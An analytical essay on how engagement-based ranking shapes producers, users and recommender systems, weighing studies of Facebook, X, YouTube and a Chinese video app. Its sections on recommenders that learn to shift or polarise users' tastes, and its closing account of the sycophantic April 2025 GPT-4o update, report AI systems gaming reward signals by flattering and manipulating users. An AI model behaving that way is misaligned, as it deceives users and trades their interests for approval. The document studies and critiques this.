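In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that led to conversation, especially among friends and family. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the scoring system in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, a September 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report based on leaked documents. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain share five, and a substantial comment thirty. The company called the total "meaningful social interactions".

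According to the same report, Facebook's researchers soon warned that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts toward outrage and sensationalism. The head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that the site's most divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Political parties in several European countries told Facebook that the change had pushed them toward attacking their opponents. One party in Poland said the new algorithm had led it to increase the negative share of its posts from an estimated 50% to 80%.

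These statements are better evidence of adaptation than a count of angry posts in people's feeds would be, because the producers themselves said that they had changed their posts on purpose and explained why. The warnings also came from inside a company that would have preferred to hear otherwise, which makes them somewhat more credible.

The 80% figure is an estimate by the party's own social media team, and a party criticised for nasty posts has an interest in blaming Facebook for them. Poland also held local elections in late 2018 and European elections in May 2019, and campaigns tend to become more negative as an election approaches. A stronger test would have counted negative posts by the same parties on Facebook and on a service that hadn't changed its ranking. If the posts had become more negative only on Facebook, the elections couldn't explain it.

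The experiments make the parties' account more believable. Kenyan journalists randomly assigned to gain from views wrote more negatively. But we can't infer from the tone of news articles how much Polish politicians changed, or whether they would have changed if comments had been given less weight. The evidence that some producers adapted to the 2018 change is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how many did or by how much.

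### Penalties for clickbait

Platforms can also reduce the reward for some kinds of content. Over several years Facebook reduced the reach of headlines that withhold or exaggerate information, links to pages stuffed with advertisements, and material copied from elsewhere. In December 2017 it also began reducing the reach of engagement bait, such as posts that ask people to tag a friend or vote by choosing an emoji. All of these had drawn plenty of engagement. In most cases when Facebook tested such penalties on random groups of users, those users were more likely to keep using the service in the long run.

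That is good evidence that users were better off without this material, or at least less inclined to leave. But these tests can't show how publishers responded. If Facebook penalises clickbait for 1% of users, a publisher that depends on clickbait loses at most 1% of its audience and has no reason to change its headlines. That changes only when the penalty applies to everyone, and then there are no unaffected users to compare against. Platforms run this kind of test all the time, so they can learn a lot about how a new ranking affects users but little about how it will affect producers.

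In the long run, users gain more than the test suggested if publishers respond to a penalty by writing honest headlines, but some of the gain disappears if publishers find a form of bait that the penalty doesn't cover. For example, a penalty on posts that ask for comments doesn't cover posts that get comments by infuriating people. Facebook introduced such a penalty and, a month later, began to give comments much more weight.

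### Pages that recopied proven posts

Some producers learned to do well on Facebook without making anything themselves. In October 2019 Jeff Allen, then a data scientist there, wrote an internal report on pages run by troll farms, organised groups that operate many accounts under false pretences. The report later leaked, and Karen Hao described it in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2021. Troll farms, many of them in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a large share of the most popular pages aimed at Christian and Black Americans. Together their pages reached 140 million Americans a month.

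The people running the pages mainly republished posts that had already drawn a lot of engagement. This was an easy way to respond to engagement data, because they didn't have to understand American readers or write convincing English. Earlier readers' engagement showed them what worked, and they could keep a post in circulation long after its first audience had moved on.

About three quarters of the people who saw these pages' posts had never followed any of the pages. Facebook showed them the posts, often because a friend had reacted to one. The troll farms therefore succeeded partly because the ranking selected their posts, but it had so much of this material to select because people had set up pages to supply it. These producers adapted by picking old content that the ranking was likely to favor, which changed who posted the content and how often.

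Copying may also reduce the number of people who make original posts. If a copied joke does as well as a new one, the copier gets attention without having to write a joke. Reddit users posted more when they received attention, so people who make original posts may post less if that attention goes to copiers instead.

Facebook's popular content didn't quickly recover. From 2021 the company published quarterly lists of its most viewed posts and links. Allen, by then at the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, found that each quarter 60% to 80% of the listed posts failed basic checks because they came from anonymous accounts or spam networks, were unoriginal, or broke Facebook's own rules. Each list contains only about 20 posts, chosen for their extreme view counts, so the lists are weak evidence of what an average user sees.

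Studies of content that has already been ranked can mislead in a related way. An internal analysis from 2019 found that low-quality posts on Facebook had higher predicted engagement than high-quality ones. A penalty on low-quality posts could produce this pattern even if quality and engagement were unrelated. Suppose there are equal numbers of good and bad posts, half of each kind are engaging, and Facebook penalises the bad ones so that only the engaging ones among them reach users. Every bad post that users see is then engaging, while only half of the good ones are. An analyst who saw only the feed would wrongly conclude that engagement rewards bad posts, when the difference came from a penalty that had succeeded in promoting good ones.

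### Engagement pay and machine-generated content

The Kenyan journalists wrote fewer articles when they were paid by the click, because each one took them over half an hour and might earn nothing. Payment by views can instead greatly increase output among people who use machines to generate an article or video in a few seconds, because an item that took almost no work is worth publishing even if it has only a small chance of an audience.

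More producers can now earn such payments. By 2023, Srinivasan writes, YouTube and the live video service Twitch shared revenue widely, while TikTok and Snapchat paid only producers with a large following. TikTok required 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past month. A threshold like this rewards a producer for building an audience quickly by any means, since he earns nothing until he has one.

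Machine-written content isn't necessarily worse than what it replaces. Serra-Garcia gave her writing task to GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, and had it write 360 summaries. When she asked it for clicks or shares, it gave less information about methods and findings and wrote in a more readable style, as the human writers had, but the changes were smaller. Even these summaries added hardly anything that wasn't in the source, whereas the human writers had filled theirs with new remarks. The results suggest that the instructions people give matter more than whether a machine does the writing. They don't show how current models would behave, since newer models are far more capable and may be better at attracting attention.

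In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024), Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied more than a hundred Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One of these images was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views. Many commenters didn't seem to realise the images weren't real, and congratulated the people in them on their cakes and carvings. Most of the pages appeared to be seeking money or followers, with no political aim. Like the troll farms, they reached many people who had never followed them.

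By late 2025, Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software, had examined the 100 most popular YouTube channels in every country for its *AI Slop Report*. It found that 278 of about 15,000 channels published only low-quality machine-generated videos, and estimated that these channels together earned about $117 million a year from advertising. Kapwing also opened a new YouTube account and judged that 104 of the first 500 short videos it received were of this kind.

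The income figure is an estimate from view counts, and Kapwing used its own judgment of what counted as low quality. The 278 channels, fewer than 2% of the total, show that some producers have found this work worth doing on a large scale. The 104 videos, about 21%, show what YouTube selects for a new viewer who hasn't yet clicked on anything. Neither count measures how many of these videos exist because of the payments, because people also make them for fun or to sell courses on how to get rich by making them.

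In July 2025, YouTube clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos don't qualify for a share of advertising revenue, which gave researchers a chance to test whether money is the main reason producers make them. If it is, channels that lose their payments should upload much less, while similar channels that were never paid should carry on as before. A fall in how often users see these videos would be weaker evidence, because YouTube can cause that through its ranking even if producers change nothing.

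## How far do engagement and stated preferences differ in practice?

Producers who optimize for engagement do readers little harm if readers mostly engage with what they want to see. Researchers have tested whether they do by comparing what people engage with on Facebook and X with what they say they want to see. The two differ most for political posts and for news from misinformation sites, but the reason is less clear.

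### Engagement with believable and unbelievable headlines

Stewart and colleagues used real news stories to test their model of producers who react to engagement. They took 20 mainstream sites and 20 misinformation sites from an earlier study's list and collected the 25 most recent stories available from each, 1,000 in all, with their Facebook engagement. Because they chose recent stories instead of popular ones, the sample included stories that had drawn little engagement. In November 2020, 1,000 Americans each read the headlines and opening lines of 20 stories and rated on a seven-point scale whether they thought each story was true. The average of about 20 such ratings tends to agree well with the verdict of professional fact-checkers.

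Headlines from mainstream sites seemed more accurate to readers on average. But as the model predicts, many headlines from misinformation sites seemed more accurate than many from mainstream sites.

Stewart and colleagues then compared each story's rated accuracy with its engagement, separately for each site. Stories rated as more accurate tended to get more engagement at mainstream sites (average correlation +0.13) and less at misinformation sites (−0.11), and chance is unlikely to explain either result. An analyst who relied on revealed preference would conclude that readers of misinformation sites like falsehoods.

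### What readers said they would click and share

To check that conclusion, Stewart and colleagues ran two survey experiments in spring 2022. One had a general sample of 511 Americans, 124 of whom said they regularly got news from at least one misinformation site. The other had 119 people recruited through Twitter advertisements. Stewart and colleagues describe them as having shared links to misinformation sites, but the advertisements targeted anyone who had engaged with those sites' content.

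All participants saw headlines from the same pool of 40, balanced between true and false stories and between left-wing and right-wing ones. They said how accurate each headline seemed and how likely they would be to click on it and to share it. All groups, including regular users of misinformation sites, were more willing to click on and share the headlines they thought were accurate.

Perceived accuracy was fairly strongly related to willingness to click and share. Among the Twitter users, headlines rated one standard deviation (the typical spread of the ratings) higher in accuracy were about half a standard deviation higher in willingness to click and 0.64 standard deviations higher in willingness to share. Stewart and colleagues found the same pattern when they used fact-checkers' verdicts instead of the respondents' own accuracy ratings. Asking about accuracy first might have put it in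 people's minds, so they repeated the survey with another general sample without doing so and got the same result.

### How the two results point to inattention

Neither result says anything about attention on its own. Stewart and colleagues infer inattention by ruling out the other kinds of reader that their model allows:

| Readers of misinformation sites | Stories that should get more engagement | Headlines they should say they prefer | Fits both results? |
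|---|---|---|---|
| Want the truth and watch closely what they get | Accurate | Accurate | No |
| Want the truth but pay too little attention | Inaccurate | Accurate | Yes |
| Want falsehoods | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | No |

The Facebook data rule out the first row, and the surveys rule out the third. The remaining explanation is that readers prefer the truth, but the site can shape their habits with a feedback strategy. This explanation is unnecessary for mainstream sites, where readers say they want accurate news and also engage more with accurate stories.

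Nobody measured how much attention the Facebook users were paying, so the argument depends on considering all the alternatives. Its list leaves some out.

One possible explanation for the difference is that a small minority of readers produces most of the engagement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misinformation site has 100 readers. Ninety-five of them engage with 2% of its accurate stories and 1% of its false ones, while the other five engage with 10% and 90%. An accurate story then gets 2.4 engagements on average and a false one gets about 5.5, even though 95% of the readers prefer the truth. A survey of typical readers would find a preference for accuracy, as Stewart and colleagues did, even if no reader was inattentive.

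The surveys might easily have missed such a minority. They took place more than a year after the Facebook engagement, with different people and different headlines. In the Twitter survey, Stewart and colleagues excluded 87 of the 206 people who started (42%) because they failed at least one attention check. Excluding inattentive people is a sensible way to find out what people want when they think about it, but the study's conclusion is about inattentive people.

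Another possibility is that false stories are more attractive for some reason other than being false. Stewart and colleagues accept that novelty may add to the effect. Partisanship could too, if a site's least believable stories are also the ones that make its readers' political opponents look worst. The balanced pool of headlines would hide this, because a story that pleases readers on one side would annoy readers on the other. Respondents may also have exaggerated how much accuracy matters to them, since saying you would share only true stories is easy and sounds responsible.

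The correlations are also small. Squaring them shows that perceived accuracy accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in engagement within a site. Random error in the ratings would have reduced the correlations, but an effect of this size could have several minor causes. Their opposite signs are stronger evidence, because a general appeal of false stories can't explain them. But the correlations ignore the order in which stories appeared, so they can't show whether a site published more false stories after its engagement rose, which is the behaviour the model depends on.

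### The same pattern without a ranking algorithm

*Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) examined over ten million posts linking to news sites on seven platforms in January 2024. It measured quality by combining experts' ratings of 11,520 news sites, and compared posts by the same user so that differences in popularity between users wouldn't affect the result. Rand also worked on the headline study.

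A user's links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more engagement than the same user's links to the highest-quality sites. The difference was in the same direction on all seven platforms, including left-leaning ones, and was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in the order they were published. A ranking algorithm therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Mosleh and colleagues suggest that people may prefer content that is novel, negative or moralising.

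This makes it more likely that low-quality news has some appeal of its own. It doesn't rule out feedback, because people who post links can also learn what their followers react to, and because the study compared whole sites while the headline study compared stories within a site. Mosleh and colleagues also observed what people engaged with and didn't ask them what they wanted, so their explanation relies on inferring preferences from engagement, an inference that the headline study calls into question.

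The gap also came more from low engagement with high-quality sources than from high engagement with low-quality ones. Links to well-known newspapers such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* got comparatively little engagement, and paywalls didn't explain the overall pattern. High-quality news still got more total engagement because people posted far more of it.

The headline study is therefore good evidence that high engagement with a misinformation site's false stories doesn't show that most of its readers want falsehoods. It is weaker evidence that inattention and producers' strategies explain the engagement.

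### Twitter's ranking in February 2023

The headline study had to compare one group's engagement with another group's answers. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) avoided this by asking users about posts from their own feeds. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the platform's engagement-based algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar tweets.

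Milli and colleagues had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which limits the scope for picking out striking results afterwards. The main differences between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations, were these:

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
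| User wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm selected were also more partisan (+0.24) and more hostile toward political opponents (+0.24). After reading them, users felt worse about the other political side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). The results were similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, labelled the tweets.

Users thus slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The difference for political tweets was modest, at 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's algorithm changed the anger in political tweets much more, by 0.75 standard deviations. If two sets of scores are bell-shaped and differ by 0.18 standard deviations, a random score from the higher set is higher than a random score from the lower set about 55% of the time. For a difference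 of 0.75, the figure is about 70%.

Some of the dislike may have been unrelated to anger, because the algorithmic feed can include tweets from strangers, whose politics people may find less interesting. The chronological feed shows only tweets from accounts the user follows. The users in the audit were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

The chronological feed isn't a fully independent baseline either. If producers had already made their tweets angrier because the algorithm rewarded anger, both feeds would contain the angrier tweets, and comparing them would understate the algorithm's effect. The algorithm also influences whom people follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which people who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed became more likely to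 follow conservative political activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 28% more posts from such accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

### Re-ranking tweets by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preference. They gave each of a user's roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 if she wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets expressed more happiness, less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political sides than the ones Twitter had chosen.

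Most of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same. Similarly, the feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's opponents. Ranking by stated preference could therefore leave people with a more one-sided view of politics than ranking by engagement does.

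Earlier research on Facebook, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found the opposite for race and religion. Ranking by stated preference showed people less content from their own group than ranking by engagement did. The difference may be because people favour their own race or religion mostly on impulse, but favour their own political side even after thinking about it.

When several tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues broke the ties in favour of the less hostile ones. This small change to the rule greatly reduced hostility without any increase in tweets from the user's own side. Many tweets tied because the survey allowed only three answers, so the platform could take something else into account without overriding what users had said.

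The simulation was exploratory, and nobody used the feed it produced. The algorithm had picked about half of the 20 tweets for their engagement, so the pool may have included few polite posts from political opponents. Users might have accepted more of these posts from a pool of thousands.

### Later studies of X

The audit describes Twitter's algorithm in early 2023. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds from 715 American users in September and October 2024. They measured stated preference more broadly, by how important each user considered 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed.

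Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of +0.30 between how important a value was to a user and how often it appeared. But the values that X's algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' values. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second study again found a mismatch for Democrats but a very slight match for Republicans.

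Epstein and colleagues also recorded what some participants did over the following 24 hours, which helps to locate the problem:

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they replied about as readily to posts that clashed with their values as to posts that matched them. Because X's ranking weights replies heavily, someone who keeps arguing with posts she dislikes may see more of them.

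The evidence for this loop is thin. The analysis of users' own behaviour covers 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those actions, about 65, were replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the explanation still needs a causal test. A person's values also differ from what she wants from a feed, since someone who cares most about helping others may open X to read about football. So a correlation of −0.15 doesn't show that users would reject the posts X promotes. Milli and colleagues asked users about that directly.

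Experiments that reorder people's feeds provide more direct evidence about cause and effect. In one, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in X users' feeds. Gauthier and colleagues report that this changed how users felt about the opposing party. According to Milli and colleagues, moving the most hostile posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. If so, X could show less of this material without losing likes or shares, although the result doesn't cover replies or time spent on the site.

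*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) ranked posts by the values that users consider most important. In one experiment, 141 people compared two versions of a feed drawn from their own X recommendations, one ranked by engagement and the other by one of their top four values, and had to identify which contained more content reflecting that value. This tested whether users could notice the change in ranking, not whether they liked it or would keep using a feed ranked that way.

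### Young adults and the news

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who used social media for news. The participants said they wanted high-quality news, but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considers unreliable. They blamed the algorithm for putting engagement ahead of quality.

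Kim and colleagues asked each participant to assemble a news feed for an invented person. These feeds were of higher quality than one designed to maximise engagement, and the participants considered them more satisfying. Choosing for someone else reduces the temptation to look good, but people may also be stricter about what others should read than about their own reading. The participants still weighed accuracy and diversity against what the person would find entertaining and relevant.

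The interviews can't show how common such a gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded people without one. Only 4 of the 38 people who met the other screening requirements showed no gap. This suggests that some gap is common, but the group was small and consisted of people who spent more than six hours a week on paid online studies.

### Engagement-ranked feeds hold users longer

People use a platform more when it ranks by engagement, which suggests that such ranking does not serve them badly overall. In platforms' own experiments, the number of people active on a given day is typically 1% to 9% higher in the long run with an engagement-ranked feed than with a chronological one, and time spent is at least 10% higher. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some users to chronological feeds for three months. On average, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and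 10% less on Instagram.

Independent evidence from X is consistent with this, though weaker. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the algorithm said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who didn't switch. Switching to the algorithm raised an overall index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Turning the algorithm off for people who were used to it lowered the index by 0.06, which could be due to chance.

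X uses the algorithmic feed by default, so the people who started with a chronological feed had chosen it, yet their behaviour moved toward the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching in either direction had no significant effect on well-being, so the extra use doesn't seem to have made people noticeably happier or unhappier. Users reported their own usage, and the researchers were paying them to stay on their assigned feed.

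Higher retention is better evidence of user value than longer sessions, but it is compatible with the audit's results. Suppose a feed has ten posts, three of them political, and ranking by engagement makes each political post worth 0.3 less to a user and each other post worth 0.2 more. The feed is then worth 0.5 more to her in total, so she has good reason to prefer it to a chronological one, even though its political posts are worse.

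A chronological feed is also a weak baseline, because it puts a dull post from a minute ago above a wonderful one from this morning. These experiments show that ranking by predicted engagement retains more users than ranking by recency, but not that it retains more than a ranking that also uses stated preferences. Some platforms have found that adding survey answers to their ranking improves retention further.

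The political result may not apply to every platform either. When Meta's users switched to chronological feeds, the share of political content they saw rose by 15% on Facebook and 5% on Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues found the opposite on X, where the algorithm showed people more political content than a chronological feed would have.

### When survey answers agree with engagement

When platforms ask users about individual posts, the answers are often close to what engagement would have predicted. Users also tend to be fairly positive about material that platforms consider sensitive, including fierce partisan politics, and reducing such material often lowers retention. In these cases, users' stated preferences match their behavior but differ from the company's preferences.

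People also often describe misinformation as "informative" or "worth my time". This can be consistent with the surveys by Stewart and colleagues, in which people preferred accurate headlines, because someone who wants accurate news may sincerely call a false story informative if he believes it. People in those surveys could tell true headlines from false ones well enough for the preference to show up on average, but they could still have made many individual mistakes.

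For false news, the size of the gap between engagement and stated preferences depends on what researchers ask. People's answers can differ sharply from their engagement when researchers ask whether they want accurate news. But the gap may disappear if researchers ask someone whether she wants more posts like a particular false one, even though she would be better off without such posts by her own standards.

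### Where the gap is widest

The widest gap researchers have measured for individual posts is in politics, and it probably comes mainly from posts that attack the user's own side. These hostile posts disappeared when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. People may also reply to such posts in anger, which would explain why replies match users' values much less well than likes and reposts do. But many users both engage with attacks on the other side and say they want them. A platform could justify removing those attacks on other grounds, but not by claiming to give users what they ask for.

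The gap appears much smaller for non-political posts. Users in the audit slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall despite disliking its political choices, so it must have either picked better non-political tweets or shown fewer political ones. But nearly all of these measurements come from Americans reading short written posts. They may not generalize well to video apps, where the main signal is how long someone keeps watching and the next clip plays automatically even if the user has had enough.

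## What do systems trained on engagement learn?

A recommender system learns what to show next from clicks on its earlier recommendations. These clicks serve as training labels, but they don't record why someone clicked, so good work, a misleading thumbnail and a batch of fake accounts can all shape later recommendations in the same way.

### Three rounds of training

Suppose a site has 100 gardening videos, 20 of them with misleading thumbnails. Viewers always click on misleading thumbnails 10% of the time and honest ones 5% of the time. In the first round, the site shows each video 1,000 times. In each later round, it divides 100,000 showings between the two kinds of video in proportion to their clicks in the previous round. The numbers are invented and real ranking is less crude, but the example illustrates the feedback loop.

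| Round | Showings, misleading | Clicks, misleading | Showings, honest | Clicks, honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 80,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 33,333 | 3,333 | 66,667 | 3,333 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 2,500 |

In the first round, a misleading video gets twice as many clicks as an honest one. By the third round it gets eight times as many, although a viewer who sees it is still only twice as likely to click on it as on an honest one. Total clicks rise from 6,000 to 7,500, so a manager who watched that figure would think each round had improved the site. If a click on an honest video is worth 1 to the viewer and a click on a misleading one is worth -0.5, total user value falls from 3,000 to zero over the three rounds.

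Producers can keep the advantage from misleading thumbnails after they stop using them. Suppose the 20 producers switch to honest thumbnails after the first round, so that every video has a click rate of 5%. Their videos still get a third of the showings and therefore a third of the clicks, which earns them a third of the next showings. Each producer keeps twice the audience of a rival that was honest from the start. Their click counts suggest lasting demand but result from the early trick. Similarly, a producer who believes that readers like falsehoods can create the figures that seem to prove it.

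Other producers can see which videos are doing well. Suppose 20 more of them adopt misleading thumbnails after each round, and the site scores their videos like others with misleading thumbnails. Videos with misleading thumbnails then get 57% of the showings in the second round and 86% in the third, compared with 33% and 50% without the copying.

A site can stop the compounding by learning from clicks per showing instead of total clicks. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) proves a version of this for systems that suggest links in a network. The correction keeps relevant items that few people saw at first from being crowded out by the items people were most likely to see at the start. In the example, the corrected figures would be 10% and 5% in every round. The misleading thumbnails would still score twice as high, because viewers click on them twice as often. The correction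 therefore makes the measurement of engagement more accurate but doesn't bring engagement closer to user value.

The loop also affects how well a system serves different users. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how, when a system's predictions are poor for some group, its members get less relevant recommendations and engage less, so the system gathers less of the data it would need to serve them better. These users may eventually leave while the system's average accuracy still looks fine.

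### One boosted video

A campaign in China shows how much a small change in exposure can affect a working recommender. In spring 2022, a short-video app with over 400 million daily users ran the campaign to encourage people to sleep more. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the app raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. The average feed contains about 400 videos a day, so this changed very little of what anyone saw.

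The campaign backfired, as Luo, Yao and Zhang report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). During the campaign week, users in the boosted group spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night than other users did, and 2.18% more time overall. The overall effect lasted about six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight. Over those eight weeks, game videos also made up a 3.9% larger share of the boosted group's feeds than of other feeds (about 4.07% of videos instead of 3.92%), while the share of videos about books was 2.4% smaller.

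Luo and colleagues argue that the demand the app found was real. On their account, the app had shown some users so few celebrity videos that ordinary engagement data could not reveal how much they liked them. The clip was a small disturbance, but many users responded to it, which corrected the app's error. The app then recommended more celebrity videos and more of what fans of celebrities tend to watch. A passing novelty would not explain why the change persisted or why it spread to other topics.

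The data also allow a gloomier explanation. Luo and colleagues analyse records of use, and in the two-systems model, use rises whether content gets better or more moreish. The app may have found videos that were harder to stop watching for people already awake at three in the morning. A survey of how they felt the next day could have helped to separate the two explanations.

Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% that week among people who saw a reminder because of the boost. Only 18% of the boosted group saw one, against 2% of the others. That is a startling increase for a clip of less than thirty seconds, and someone should repeat the experiment on another platform before anyone relies on the figure.

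### Forged engagement

The clicks discussed so far came from viewers reacting to something they saw. Forged engagement comes from false accounts, automated programs, people paid to click, or groups who secretly arrange to share the same posts. It contains no information about what anyone wants to see, whereas clicks on a misleading thumbnail contain some information about what catches people's attention.

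De Pasquale and colleagues note that click farms exist partly because early engagement is rewarded. A platform has to judge a new item on little evidence, so a few forged clicks can change its apparent click rate a lot. If a new video gets 50 real clicks from its first 1,000 showings, 50 forged clicks raise its rate from 5% to 10%. For an established video with 5,000 clicks from 100,000 showings, 50 forged clicks raise the rate only from 5% to 5.05%.

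Forged engagement can lead to real engagement. When forged clicks cause a platform to show a new video to more people, some of them click because they are interested. If the platform later finds and deletes the forged clicks, the real ones that followed remain in its data. By then, the producer may also have gained followers, and the video may have risen in the rankings and been copied by other producers.

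*Hijacking online reviews* (2026) examines how a few forgeries can affect rating systems that favour popular items. It cites Lappas, Sabnis and Valkanas, who showed that fake reviews can change how visible something is online as well as how good it looks. It also describes a study by Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian in which a single malicious bot indirectly influenced a group's outcome through a recommender. Some systems use reviews to build descriptions of users and items, so a false review can affect recommendations well beyond the item it is about.

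These studies show that small amounts of forged engagement can have large effects under some conditions. They don't estimate how much of an ordinary feed appears because of forged engagement. A platform can count the false accounts it removes, but it can't directly count the ones it misses.

To detect forged engagement, platforms generally look for behaviour that is rare among people acting independently. If five hundred accounts joined in the same week and like the same thirty videos within minutes of each other, they are probably coordinated. Platforms also check whether accounts do anything besides promote certain items, and they use accounts they have already caught to train systems that recognise similar ones.

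Such methods can mistake genuine engagement for fake engagement, and they can also miss fakes. When a band releases a song, thousands of fans may agree to share it within the hour. Their behaviour is coordinated, but they really do want the song. Patient forgers can escape detection because they look much like ordinary users.

### Users who become easier to predict

A system can also raise engagement by changing what users want. Suppose a user would click on 60 of every 100 gardening videos a site showed her. She would click on only 40% of the first 20 videos she saw about a celebrity feud, but by then she would care how it ended and would click on 90% of the rest. If the site showed her 100 feud videos, she would click on 8 of the first 20 and 72 of the other 80, for a total of 80.

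A system trained only to get the next click would stay with gardening, but one trained to get the most clicks over a month would choose the feud if the pattern appeared in its data. Nobody at the company would have to intend this or know about it. A change in users' preferences caused by the system is called induced preference change.

The main study of this incentive, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), simulated users whose tastes drift toward those they expect their feed to satisfy. All the users began with similar tastes. Users chose less erratically when they had certain other tastes, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting them toward those tastes. The study compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with two that maximised engagement over the whole interaction, one of which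 was penalised for shifting users' tastes.

The columns below give three scores for each recommender's choices. The first is based on users' tastes at the time, the second on their original tastes, and the third on the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
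| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one. But the content its users consumed had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. Adding the penalty prevented most of the shift and reduced the far-sighted recommender's engagement by about 30%.

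The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not that it is strong in practice. Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that a far-sighted system would act on the incentive. The penalised system does well in the last two columns partly because they trained it on those measures. It is also unclear why original tastes should be the standard. If a woman comes to love opera, every performance she now enjoys would score poorly by her old tastes. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and treat a large shift in tastes as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of harm.

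*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) tested a recommender that used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which actions lead to later rewards. The recommender consistently learned to polarise simulated users' political views with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their new views then succeeded more often.

It is uncertain how many deployed systems optimise far enough ahead for the incentive to change users to matter. Carroll and colleagues point to work at YouTube and Meta on recommenders that learn from long-term results. De Pasquale and colleagues, writing four years later, call such methods largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. Platforms that want to replace clicks with retention face a trade-off, because maximising retention requires optimising for results weeks ahead, which increases the reward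 for changing users.

Users may sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their tastes from drifting, a behavior that *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models. This makes engagement harder to interpret, because a user who skips a video knowing he would like it too much leaves the same record as one who finds it dull.

Evidence from real people is much more limited. In the laboratory study *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), participants rated songs from 1 to 9 after seeing a system's prediction of whether they would like each one. Predictions of dislike influenced their ratings more when they trusted the system more. So recommendations can shift stated preferences, at least during one session. Testing whether a deployed recommender has learned to exploit this would take a much longer experiment,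 with tastes measured outside the platform. The sleep campaign can't answer that question, because a newly discovered taste and a newly created one produce the same viewing records.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings resembles a producer who adapts to his engagement figures. Users give some of its responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and it changes how it writes based on those ratings. Its makers train it partly by reinforcement learning, in which one or more reward signals score its responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

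In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

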